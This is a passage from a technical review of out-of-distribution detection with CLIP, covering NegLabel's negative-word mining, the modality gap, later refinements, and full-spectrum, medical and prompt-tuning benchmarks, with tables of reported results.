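To limit such accidents, NegLabel splits the words into 100 groups of 100, computes a score in each group and averages the scores. If "tundra" is the only word that fits the dog in the snow, the dog scores nearly 100% in the other 99 groups and averages 99.3%. The wolf would also average 99.3% if "tundra" were the only word that fit it, so a low score now requires matches in many groups. Unknown images seem to match in many groups often enough for this to help, since grouping cut the share of them that passed from 28.2% to 25.4%.

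That 25.4% is an average over four collections of unknown images, with the ImageNet names as the list, CLIP-B/16 as the model and a threshold that keeps 95% of known images. In the same test, 43.9% of unknown images passed with MCM. Ten thousand words drawn at random from WordNet lowered the figure to 34.7%, so about half the gain comes from having real words at all and half from choosing them. More words are not always better, since with 50,000 the figure rose from 25.4% to 31.7%.

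The prompt template matters as much as how the negative words are mined. NegLabel's 25.4% depends on the template "The nice [class].", while "A photo of a [class]." gives 36.8% and "A dark photo of a [class]." gives 54.0%.

### The modality gap

CLIP puts images and texts in different regions of a shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They traced it to the start of training, when each encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone and the two cones point in different directions. The contrastive loss then keeps them some distance apart. Other researchers attribute the gap to the loss, too little training, or captions that carry less information than the images, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) shows that a matching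 image and text typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and that image vectors are much more similar to one another than to text vectors.

Ordinary classification works despite the modality gap because it compares each image only with texts. If every text vector had the same offset, an image's cosines with all the class names would shift by about the same amount, and a common shift does not change the softmax output. This may be why narrowing the average gap does not reliably help. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), a linear correction steadily narrowed the gap on ten datasets, but accuracy eventually fell.

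NegLabel's mining step, however, compares texts with texts. Split a word's vector into a part $a$, along the directions in which images vary, and a part $b$ at right angles to them. An image's cosine with the word depends only on $a$, but the cosine between two words is

$$a\cdot a' + b\cdot b'.$$

Two words can therefore look far apart because their $b$ parts differ, even though the same images match both. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) makes the related objection that CLIP's training loss acts on distances between images and texts, while NegLabel selects negative words by distances between texts.

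Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, give an example of where text distance misleads. An ImageNet photograph of a beach has a cosine of 0.275 with "beach" and 0.315 with "costa rica", which had passed as a negative word although the picture was not taken there. (The cause may be that many captions of beach pictures mention Costa Rica.)

Text distance can also fail in the other direction. *Activation Matters* objects that words far from the known classes may respond weakly to unknown images too. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the 100 words farthest from the class names let through 99.2% of unknown images, compared with 45.0% for 100 random words.

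### Two repairs from May 2026

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, start from the point that no distance rule guarantees that a "far" word is unrelated to the known classes. They treat the dictionary as a mixture in which a fraction $\pi$ of the words relate to some known class and the rest are true negatives. Let $\bar Q$ be the average of $e^{\cos/\tau}$ over dictionary words and $\bar P$ the same average over the related words. The average over the true negatives is then

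$$\bar N=\frac{\bar Q-\pi\bar P}{1-\pi}.$$

This value, times the number of words, replaces the sum over negative words in NegLabel's score. To estimate $\bar Q$, the method takes 12,000 words from the most crowded parts of the text space, whereas NegLabel takes the farthest ones. Nobody has a list of the related words, so the method imitates them by adding slight random noise to the text vectors of the class names. It sets $\pi$ to 0.5.

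The subtraction probably matters less than the new choice of words. The noise is so small that $\bar P$ is close to the average of $e^{s_k/\tau}$ over the known names, which is the numerator of the score divided by $K$. Subtracting $\bar P$ therefore removes a nearly fixed fraction of the numerator, which changes the values but hardly changes the order of the images within a group of words.

In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) change what the image is compared with. They prove that the best vector for a class, given labelled images, is a weighted sum of image vectors, with positive weights for images of the class and negative weights for the others. A text vector usually has a part that no such sum can reproduce, and the size of that part gives a lower bound on the mismatch between the text vector and the best vector. But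 CLIP-B/16 has only 512 dimensions, and a few thousand varied images will normally span all of them. The bound is then zero, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

It starts from NegLabel's text vectors, both the known names and the 10,000 negative words, and moves them as unlabelled test images arrive. If an image's NegLabel score is at least 0.95, it updates the known vectors; if the score is at most 0.05, it updates the negative ones; anything in between changes nothing. With $z$ the image vector, the update for a class vector $w_y$ works out as

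$$w_y \leftarrow \text{normalise}\left(w_y+\frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,(p_y-q_y)\,z\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability from frozen CLIP, $q_y$ the probability from the current vectors, $\kappa$ a temperature of 0.05, and $\eta$ a step size that shrinks as more images come in. A vector moves towards an image when frozen CLIP gives it more probability than the current vectors do. The final score is NegLabel's formula with the moved vectors.

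These are the shares of unknown images that pass in the ImageNet test:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.8% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 38.7% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.5% | 5.0% | 28.6% | 17.1% | 12.8% |

The average AUROC rises from 90.8% for MCM to 94.2%, 94.5% and 97.8%. The method in the last row has an advantage over the others because it learns from the unlabelled test images, including the unknown ones. AdaNeg, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison for it because AdaNeg also learns from the test stream. Combined with NegLabel, AdaNeg let through 18.9% of unknown images.

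The test is flawed because some of its supposedly unknown images show known classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check that found an ImageNet class in 59.5% of sampled Places images and 25.6% of Textures images, and their own check found 26.2% for SUN. If those shares hold throughout and such images score like ordinary known ones, a perfect system that keeps 95% of known images would accept about 57% of Places, 25% of SUN and 24% of Textures as known. NegLabel already accepts less than that on Places and SUN. Some of the progress in the table may therefore come from telling image collections apart rather than recognising unknown classes.

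Hu and colleagues also tested near unknowns, using SSB-hard and the more carefully checked NINCO. Their method wrongly accepted 52.9% of them as known, compared with 69.5% for NegLabel and 79.0% for MCM, so at least part of the gain is real.

### When the known images change their look

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with four variants of ImageNet as the known images. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of images for the same classes. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ImageNet-A contains images that an older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, so it is closer to a set of hard known images than to a change of style. The unknown images came from the same four collections as before. Each cell gives the share of unknown images that pass, then the AUROC:

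| Known images | MCM | NegLabel | Peng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.9% / 90.8% | 25.4% / 94.2% | 22.4% / 94.5% | 12.8% / 97.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.6% / 87.4% | 29.8% / 93.1% | 26.7% / 93.5% | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 70.1% / 82.3% | 27.4% / 93.6% | 26.1% / 93.9% | 10.7% / 98.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.7% / 76.7% | 20.6% / 94.5% | 18.4% / 94.8% | 4.9% / 98.9% |
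| ImageNet-A | 80.9% / 72.2% | 43.2% / 87.9% | 38.7% / 89.1% | 21.0% / 96.2% |

(For sketches against Places, Peng and colleagues print 68.46%, but their average only works out with 38.46%.)

MCM gets worse on every variant, and on ImageNet-A it lets through four in five unknown images. NegLabel loses only two to four points on ImageNet-V2 and the sketches, and it does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, however, it loses 18 points, letting through most of the unknown images from Textures (64.3%) and Places (60.1%) but few from iNaturalist (4.1%). The new mining recovers one to five points on the variants. Moving the vectors recovers far more. On all three variants that Hu and colleagues tried, it lets through fewer unknown images than NegLabel does on ordinary ImageNet.

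Jiang and colleagues attribute NegLabel's stability to the sum in its numerator. CLIP may divide the probability for a sketch of a husky between "husky" and "malamute", which lowers the MCM score, but NegLabel's sum includes both probabilities. This explanation is plausible, though they found little difference between the sum and the maximum on ordinary ImageNet without grouping (28.2% and 27.5% pass). The stability may come mostly from the negative words themselves.

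Two features of the test make it easier than real use. The test resets the threshold for each variant to keep 95% of the sketches or renditions, whereas a deployed system would keep the threshold it got from photographs. The unknown images also never change, so the test compares sketches of known classes with photographs of unknown ones. A method that builds its class vectors from the test images may partly learn this difference in style, which would help explain why Hu and colleagues' method does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. By contrast, the benchmarks ImageNet-FS-X and Wilds-FS-X change the style of both known and unknown images.

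### Learned prompts for known and negative words

The choice of hand-written template can change NegLabel's result by more than ten points, so *LAPT* (Label-driven Automated Prompt Tuning; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) learns the template instead. It resembles CoOp but trains two prefixes of two vectors each, one shared by all known names and one by all negative words. The loss covers both groups, so LAPT's training, unlike CoOp's, includes images whose correct answer is not on the class list.

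LAPT needs only the class names from the user. For each known name and each negative word, it retrieves photographs from a set of about 60 million web images, and it generates a picture instead if the retrieved one has a cosine similarity below 0.3 with the name or word. It then creates more training examples by mixing in two ways. The first blends an image vector with the text vector of the same class, to reduce the effect of badly matched pictures. The second blends a known image with a negative one, and their labels in the same proportion, which fills the empty region between the known classes and the distant negative words.

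In the ImageNet test with four collections, LAPT let through 23.4% of unknown images, two percentage points fewer than NegLabel. On near unknowns the rate fell further, from 68.2% to 58.9%, and accuracy on known images rose from 66.8% to 67.9%. The learned prompts can also be combined with moving the vectors. Adding them lowered Hu and colleagues' rate from 12.8% to 10.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, which pools ordinary ImageNet with ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C (photographs with added blur, noise and other damage) and sets one threshold for all of them:

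| | Near unknowns, ImageNet only | Near unknowns, pooled | Far unknowns, ImageNet only | Far unknowns, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.0% | 85.4% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| NegLabel | 68.2% | 76.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| LAPT | 58.9% | 71.2% | 24.9% | 33.1% |

When the appearance of known images changes, LAPT's lead over NegLabel shrinks from nine points to five on near unknowns and disappears on far ones. Much of the benefit of its learned prompts therefore does not carry over.

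### Hard known images and near unknowns

A longer list gives an image of a known class more chances to match a negative word. Ansari and colleagues collected ImageNet images that are rejected for this reason by CSP, a refinement of NegLabel that makes better use of adjectives. A photograph of a daisy has a cosine of 0.319 with "daisy" but 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy" and 0.342 with "african daisy". If the score used only these three labels, it would be about 3%. CLIP tends to score specific names higher than general ones, so any subtype of a known class is a risky negative word. NegLabel's percentile rule does little to remove such words, because an African daisy is close to one ImageNet name and far from most of the other 999. Other rejected images show two things at once, such as a bee (0.302) on a tickseed sunflower (0.319).

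NegRefine asks a language model whether each negative word is a proper noun or a subtype of one of the ten nearest class names, and deletes the word if so. When an image matches both a class name and a negative word, NegRefine scores the image against the two combined. In one example, "bee and tickseed sunflower" scores 0.344, well above the flower alone, which is evidence that the image contains a bee. On four collections with few mislabelled images, NegRefine accepted 30.1% of unknown images as known, compared with 35.1% for NegLabel.

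The filter only acts on the words, so it does not help with poor-quality images. A blurred or badly lit photo of a dog has a low cosine similarity with "dog", and some of the thousands of negative words may then score higher. NegLabel's losses on ImageNet-A are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues' method adds another risk, because a known image that scores below 0.05 pulls the negative vectors towards itself.

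Negative words that help reject near unknowns can also cause hard known images to be rejected. To reject a keyboard when "computer" is on the list, the system needs "keyboard" or a similar word among the negative words, but that word will also match many photographs of computers. Mining by distance leaves such words out whenever a class has many relatives on the list. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so the name of a missing breed is close to far more than fifty class names and fails the percentile rule. With pet breeds as the list and unrelated pictures as the unknown images, NegLabel let through 0.07% of the unknown images, compared with 1.7% for MCM. On NINCO, with the ImageNet list, NegLabel still let through 68.7%, and NegRefine 62.0%.

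## Known and unknown classes in a changed image style: ImageNet-FS-X and Wilds-FS-X

The tests on ImageNet variants in the previous section changed the style of only the known images. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built three benchmarks in which known and unknown images come from the same sources. They measured the AUROC of nine CLIP-based methods on each benchmark, all with CLIP-B/16.

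### Sibling classes on opposite sides

ImageNet-X keeps the image style unchanged but makes the known and unknown classes hard to tell apart. The 1,000 ImageNet classes share 558 parent categories in the WordNet hierarchy. Noda and colleagues split each parent's classes evenly between known and unknown, then adjusted the split so that each side has 500 classes and 25,000 photographs. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees are unknown.

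Some classes have no sibling on the other side of the split between known and unknown classes. The 1,000 classes fall under 558 parents, so at least 116 are the only child of their parent, and their nearest unknown relative is at best a cousin.

On easier unknown images (plants and animals, textures, and varied web photographs), the nine methods had AUROCs between 90.4% and 94.8%. On ImageNet-X, they ranged from 67.4% to 81.0%. NegLabel had the highest AUROC on the easier images but ranked eighth on ImageNet-X, with 72.2% compared with 74.3% for plain MCM, probably because its mining rule leaves out most siblings of listed classes.

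### The same split in cartoons and damaged photographs

Full-spectrum detection means rejecting unknown classes while accepting known ones in any image style. Earlier full-spectrum tests on ImageNet, such as the one in OpenOOD v1.5, added images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to the known classes only. ImageNet-FS-X adds them to both known and unknown classes, using the class split from ImageNet-X. Whether a cartoon of an animal counts as known then depends on whether its breed is one of the known classes.

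The benchmark has 100,000 images. Half are the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-X, 30,000 come from ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C supply 10,000 each. (The printed class counts for ImageNet-R, 495 known and 492 unknown, can't be right, since that collection covers only 200 classes.)

Five of the nine methods are zero-shot: MCM, NegLabel, GL-MCM, EOE and CLIPN. GL-MCM scores parts of the image as well as the whole, EOE asks a language model for names of likely unknown classes, and CLIPN has an extra text encoder, trained beforehand, for prompts with "no". The other four are few-shot methods, which learn prompts from a few labelled images of each known class. CoOp learns ordinary prompts, LoCoOp also trains on image regions that don't show the class, NegPrompt also learns negative prompts, and IDPrompt trains on random crops of the images.

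| Method | Labelled images per class | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 74.32% | 68.83% | 5.49 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 75.36% | 70.79% | 4.57 |
| NegLabel | 0 | 72.15% | 68.50% | 3.65 |
| EOE | 0 | 77.07% | 71.76% | 5.31 |
| CLIPN | 0 | 77.08% | 69.81% | 7.27 |
| CoOp | 16 | 76.63% | 69.41% | 7.22 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 73.74% | 68.40% | 5.34 |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 80.95% | 75.14% | 5.81 |
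| IDPrompt | 1 | 67.42% | 62.28% | 5.14 |

Every method got worse, but their ranking changed little (the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.90). NegLabel declined the least, consistent with its stability in the earlier tests.

The pooled figures combine sources with very different results. All nine methods had their highest AUROC on the ordinary photographs and their lowest on ImageNet-C, where it was more than 20% lower. For MCM, it was less than 60%, not far from chance. Given four pictures of a piano, a known class, MCM and CoOp easily accepted the ordinary photograph but struggled with the three from the variants, one of which was the same photograph with noise added. NegPrompt confidently accepted all four.

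Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, also applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest strength, to both known and unknown images. All 1,000 ImageNet classes were known, and the unknown images came from five other collections. MCM's AUROC fell from 96.4% to 81.4%, and the share of unknown images it accepted as known rose from 14.4% to 63.1%. For LoCoOp, that share rose from 10.7% to 58.0%. The figures before corruption look odd, because MCM normally accepts about 43% of unknown images in the ImageNet test, with an AUROC of about 91%, as *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports. Four of the five collections are of the usual kind, and the fifth contains images that fool ordinary classifiers, which should make the test harder. Corruption probably does make detection worse, but the size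 of the effect is uncertain.

### Do tuned prompts lose more?

Noda and colleagues conclude that few-shot methods lose more than zero-shot ones when the style changes, because training makes them depend on the style of the training images. Their averages support this only weakly. The four few-shot methods lost 5.9 points on average and the five zero-shot methods lost 5.3. CLIPN, a zero-shot method, lost the most. Without it, the average zero-shot loss is 4.8 points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on one method.

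It is fairer to compare each tuned method with the zero-shot method that uses the same score. CoOp, which uses MCM, lost 7.2 points, while MCM with a static prompt lost 5.5. LoCoOp, which uses GL-MCM, lost 5.3 points, while zero-shot GL-MCM lost 4.6. Both differences agree with the claim, but both are under two points. CoOp still did better than MCM after the change of style, though its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6.

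The results for the separate sources give the claim some further support. The zero-shot methods performed similarly on ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) and ImageNet-R (cartoons, sculptures and the like). CoOp and NegPrompt, which were trained on ordinary photographs, did noticeably worse on ImageNet-R. Prompt tuning therefore seems to add some dependence on style here, but the effect is small compared with the loss it causes on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

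### Camera traps and satellite images

Wilds-FS-X replaces the artificial style changes with ones that occur in practice. It takes its images from two parts of Wilds, a benchmark for image shifts in real applications.

iWildCam consists of pictures from camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists use to photograph wild animals. It has 181 animal classes and one class for empty frames. Noda and colleagues drew 91 animals at random as known and made the other 90, plus the empty frames, unknown. The shift is a change of camera location. FMoW consists of satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, 31 of them known, and the shift is a change of year. In both cases the test pools images from the same cameras or years as the training images ("Test-ID") with images from new ones ("Test").

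| Method | AUROC, iWildCam | AUROC, FMoW | Accuracy, iWildCam Test-ID | Accuracy, FMoW Test-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 76.42% | 52.80% | 7.63% | 20.14% |
| GL-MCM | 72.46% | 52.85% | 7.63% | 20.14% |
| NegLabel | 78.74% | 53.73% | 7.63% | 20.14% |
| EOE | 62.71% | 55.45% | 7.63% | 20.14% |
| CLIPN | 61.60% | 55.89% | 7.63% | 20.14% |
| CoOp | 71.35% | 56.44% | 40.79% | 37.97% |
| LoCoOp | 65.50% | 55.99% | 45.43% | 38.57% |
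| NegPrompt | 57.62% | 56.33% | 36.24% | 35.62% |
| IDPrompt | 60.18% | 51.37% | 9.27% | 24.94% |

(The zero-shot methods share one accuracy figure for each dataset.)

On iWildCam, CoOp raised accuracy from 7.63% to 40.79%, but AUROC fell from MCM's 76.42% to 71.35%. LoCoOp was the most accurate method, but its AUROC was 11 points below MCM's. NegPrompt, the best method on both ImageNet benchmarks, came last. Noda and colleagues think the extra training helps a model classify but makes it worse at detecting small differences between known and unknown classes.

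That doesn't make frozen CLIP the better system, because AUROC ignores whether known images get the right label. With 7.63% accuracy, MCM's H-score on the Test-ID images could not exceed about 14% even if it rejected every unknown image, while CoOp's limit would be 58%. Frozen CLIP gives few correct species names, but a user who only wants unusual pictures flagged may still prefer it. The empty frames may also inflate MCM's AUROC, since a picture without an animal probably matches no animal name clearly.

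In both datasets, the zero-shot methods did better on the new cameras and years than on the old ones. Noda and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP's pretraining. But frozen CLIP was never trained on the old cameras, so the new ones are no more of a shift for it. The mix of species at the new locations may be easier. CoOp, LoCoOp and IDPrompt, which were trained on the old iWildCam cameras, did better on those, as expected.

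On FMoW, no method exceeded 56.5% at detecting unknown classes, which is close to chance. Prompt tuning nearly doubled the accuracy but did not change detection much. The raw cosine beat MCM on De la Jara and colleagues' land-use images, but the unknown images there came from other collections, whereas in FMoW both the known and unknown classes are buildings and land seen from above.

CLIP does not fail on all satellite images, however. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) split PatternNet, a collection of satellite images, into known classes (19 of them) and unknown ones. Zero-shot CLIP labelled 70.1% of the known images correctly and had an AUROC of 72.5%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, without the text encoder, reached 99.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 96.3%. So for PatternNet, CLIP's image vectors hold the information needed to separate the classes,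 and the comparison with text loses much of it. Nobody has shown this for FMoW.

No method did best on all the benchmarks, and De la Jara and colleagues found the same with 17 sets of known images. Each of their seven scores let through more than 80% of unknown images on at least one set. For paintings and infographics, the scores that use only the class list all let through at least 49%. NegLabel let through 13.1 percentage points fewer unknown images than MCM on ImageNet, but 38.4 points more when the known images were handwritten digits. The negative words it mined for the two sets overlapped by about 90%.

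### What happens to a threshold set on clean photographs

A method can keep its AUROC when the images change and still fail in use, because its threshold stays fixed. The share of known images that the system then wrongly rejects is

$$P(S < \lambda \mid \text{known class, changed look}),$$

which depends on the threshold $\lambda$, whereas AUROC does not.

Suppose the scores of known photographs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of unknown photographs follow the same curve around −1. The threshold that keeps 95% of the known photographs is then −1.645. If a new style lowers every score by 1, this happens:

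| | Photographs | New style |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the style | 76% | 76% |
| Known images rejected | 5% | 26% |
| Unknown images accepted | 74% | 36% |

If the new style lowers every score by 2, the system rejects 64% of the known images, but the AUROC stays at 76%. If instead the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the system rejects 14% of known images. In Noda and colleagues' score plots, known scores are spread more widely in ImageNet-FS-X than in ImageNet-X.

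In this example, where every score is 1 lower in the new style, pooling the two styles in equal numbers, as ImageNet-FS-X roughly does, lowers the AUROC only from 76% to 73.5%. Known images in the new style often score below unknown photographs, but known photographs score above unknown images in the new style more often, so the two effects partly cancel. If only the known images include the new style, as in the older full-spectrum tests, the AUROC falls to 63%. Real results fit this pattern. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the older design with frozen CLIP, and the AUROC fell by 8.9 points against near unknowns from NINCO (75.1% to 66.2%) and by 6.6 points against iNaturalist (88.5% to 81.9%). MCM lost 5.5 points on ImageNet-FS-X, but the unknown classes differ, so the comparison is rough.

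FPR95 doesn't fill the gap either, because it resets the threshold for each test. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, come closest to measuring the rate that matters. They collected 31,807 images of 637 unlisted classes from a larger version of ImageNet and checked them by hand, so that they differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs in class but hardly in look. They then set the threshold to reject 75% of these unknown images and counted how many correctly labelled known images it also rejected:

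| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

(A logit is a classifier's raw output for one class, before the softmax. ViM is a more elaborate score that also uses the classifier's internal features.)

With the plain softmax score, the system rejected more than half of its correct answers on damaged photographs, and the newer scores were worse. These were ImageNet classifiers, not CLIP, and their threshold was set using unknown images instead of a 95% rule. CLIP may well reject fewer correct answers. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests, adding the changed images cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 69.2% to 48.8%, but cut zero-shot CLIP's only from 67.0% to 59.2%. However, no published study appears to report CLIP's rejection rate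 with a threshold set on clean photographs.

### When a changed look counts as a reason to reject

Some researchers disagree with the premise of these tests, that a detector should accept known classes in a changed style. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some recent studies decide image by image, for example by whether the model gets the label right. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tunes CLIP on ImageNet photographs and then treats all of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch as unknown. One of the tests in *ΔEnergy* (2025) is instead to separate those same variants from images of unknown classes.

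The medical benchmark in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* also counts a changed look as something to detect. It covers three fields, and each has two known conditions, one or two unknown diseases, and images of the known conditions with a different origin:

| Field | Known | Unknown disease | Changed look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | normal, diabetic retinopathy | macular degeneration, glaucoma | ultra-wide-field photographs |
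| Tissue slides | benign, adenocarcinoma | squamous cell carcinoma | colon tissue instead of lung |
| Chest X-rays | normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |

Ju and colleagues, who built it, also added 300 everyday photographs from ImageNet. For each field, they tested several scores on the model that best recognised the known conditions: FLAIR for eyes, UniMedCLIP for chests and QuiltNet for tissue. They trained CoOp on 50 labelled images per class. The "detailed prompts" describe each condition at several levels, such as the type of image, the part of the body and the form of the lesion.

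| Model | Method | Unknown disease | Changed look | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | MCM | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| FLAIR | MCM, detailed prompts | 66.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| FLAIR | CoOp | 70.3% | 45.6% | 90.4% |
| UniMedCLIP | MCM | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| UniMedCLIP | MCM, detailed prompts | 71.1% | 82.5% | 35.1% |
| UniMedCLIP | CoOp | 76.4% | 83.5% | 56.2% |
| QuiltNet | MCM | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
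| QuiltNet | MCM, detailed prompts | 63.0% | 37.5% | 59.3% |
| QuiltNet | CoOp | 67.2% | 55.6% | 66.4% |

MCM was barely better than chance at detecting unknown diseases in all three fields. CoOp improved detection by 11 to 23 points, although it had worsened detection on iWildCam. Having only two conditions on the list and more training images may both have helped.

The "changed look" column gives the AUROC for telling the changed images from ordinary known ones. Ju and colleagues count a high value as a success because a hospital could pass a flagged image to a specialised model. Clinics do have reasons to flag a CT scan fed to an X-ray system by mistake, and the COVID-19 test of 2022 likewise treated CT scans as images to reject. But in a system that should accept an ultra-wide-field photograph of a diseased eye, the 87.7% would be a fault, because such photographs would score well below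 the usual ones and a threshold set on those would reject many of them. A value near 50% would be better there. These figures aren't comparable with those on ImageNet-FS-X, although both benchmarks are called "full-spectrum".

### Shift that grows over time

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) tests known classes whose appearance changes. Two of its datasets, CLEAR100 and CLEAR10, contain photographs of the same classes from ten successive periods. The third, CORe50, contains objects recorded in ten sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. The unknown images come from five collections of captioned pictures, including COCO, which shows everyday scenes.

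Their method requires a caption for every test image and combines four scores:

$$S = S_{\text{image, names}} + \beta\, S_{\text{image, pattern}} - \gamma\, S_{\text{caption, names}} - \eta\, S_{\text{caption, pattern}}$$

The first is how well the image fits its best-matching class name. The second is how close the image's softmax probabilities come to one of the class averages, which the method computes from labelled images of each class in the current period. The last two make the same comparisons for the caption. Training adjusts only $\beta$ and $\eta$ and leaves CLIP frozen. It penalises changes in an image's score when the image is blurred or compressed, and changes from one period to the next in the share of known images above the threshold.

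The minus signs are hard to justify. Naiknaware and Sekeh reason that the caption of an unknown image may resemble a class name while the picture doesn't. But the caption of a known image will often name its class too, which would lower the image's score.

These are their results for CLEAR100 with COCO as the unknown images. They include the share of unknown images that pass and the AUROC. DPM is an earlier method that uses only the first two scores.

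| Method | Period 2 | Period 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 31.1% / 92.8% | 39.3% / 90.4% |
| LoCoOp | 24.8% / 94.9% | 30.8% / 93.1% |
| DPM | 41.5% / 88.2% | 46.7% / 85.6% |
| T-QPM | 17.4% / 96.7% | 20.5% / 95.8% |

The reported comparison, in which every method gets worse over time but T-QPM does so more slowly, is not reliable. On CLEAR100, MCM's share rises by exactly 8.2 points between the two periods for each of the five unknown collections, and LoCoOp's by exactly 6.0. With the smaller CLIP-B/32, both methods' shares are 2.0 points higher than with CLIP-B/16 throughout. On CORe50, DPM's shares with the smaller model are 1.15 times those with the larger one in period 2 and 1.18 times in period 8, again for all five collections. Separate measurements wouldn't normally produce such regular differences. T-QPM's result for period 2 is also 17.4% in the main comparison but 10.3% in two other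 tables for the same model and datasets.

On JPEG-compressed images from CLEAR100, T-QPM reached an AUROC of about 99% in period 7, higher than on the clean images in either period above. Only the known images were compressed, and the training had included compressed ones, so the method may partly have learned to recognise compression as a sign of a known class.

Naiknaware and Sekeh fix their threshold in the first period and keep it for all later ones, as a real system would. But they report only AUROC and FPR95, neither of which uses that threshold, so their results don't show how many known images still pass the threshold in period 8.

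## Prompt tuning on several image domains

On ImageNet-FS-X, CoOp still detected unknown classes slightly better than plain MCM after the change of style. Prompt tuning looks far worse on collections with several image domains. On PACS, the reported H-score is 76.77% for frozen CLIP and 26.87% for CoOp. Tuning tends to make a model more confident about images of unlisted classes, but the size of this gap also depends on thresholds that the papers do not state.

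### Testing on a domain left out of training

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In a leave-one-domain-out test, researchers train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth. They do this once for each test domain and report the average. In the open version, the test domain also contains classes absent from training, and the model should label those images "unknown".

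Singha, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Prompt, the only Lacuna*, ran the open test with CLIP-B/32 on PACS and five other collections. Their aim was to present ODG-CLIP, which trains a prompt for the unknown class on generated images, but they also tested frozen CLIP and several existing prompt-tuning methods. The *Supplementary Materials* to their paper list the classes of each collection by number. For the five collections that matter here, the lists work out as follows:

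| Collection | Test domains | Known classes | Known classes in the test | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, painting, cartoon, sketch | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| VLCS | four older photo collections | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photos | 54 | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-Dataset | four domains of DomainNet | 48 | 23 | 20 |
| Mini-DomainNet | clip art, photo, painting, sketch | 90 | 40 | 36 |

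(Multi-Dataset uses three other collections for training, so its four test domains are always new.)

The training domains do not share all their classes. In PACS, one training domain has dogs, elephants and guitars, another has dogs, giraffes and horses, and the last has elephants, giraffes and houses. The only class missing from all of them is "person". VLCS has birds, cars, chairs and dogs in training, and its only unknown class is also "person". Results on these two collections therefore depend entirely on what a model does with pictures of people. (A remark about generated images in the same paper calls "person" a known class of PACS, which contradicts the split.)

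### H-scores before and after tuning

*The Finer the Better*, which introduces a method called SeeCLIP, prints a comparison on these five collections. Besides CoOp, it includes three later tuning methods. CoCoOp adds to the learned context a vector computed from each image. MaPLe learns prompts for the image encoder as well as the text encoder, and PromptSRC does the same while penalising the tuned model for drifting away from frozen CLIP. None of the four uses generated images or a prompt for the unknown class. Each cell gives the accuracy on known classes, then the H-score, in percent:

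| Collection | Frozen CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp | MaPLe | PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 95.16 / 76.77 | 78.77 / 26.87 | 85.76 / 32.93 | 93.97 / 48.47 | 94.53 / 43.32 |
| VLCS | 91.84 / 72.94 | 92.02 / 39.26 | 89.47 / 37.01 | 89.70 / 43.33 | 90.13 / 42.78 |
| Office-Home | 81.43 / 63.62 | 73.85 / 36.26 | 75.38 / 34.38 | 79.47 / 33.06 | 80.21 / 36.40 |
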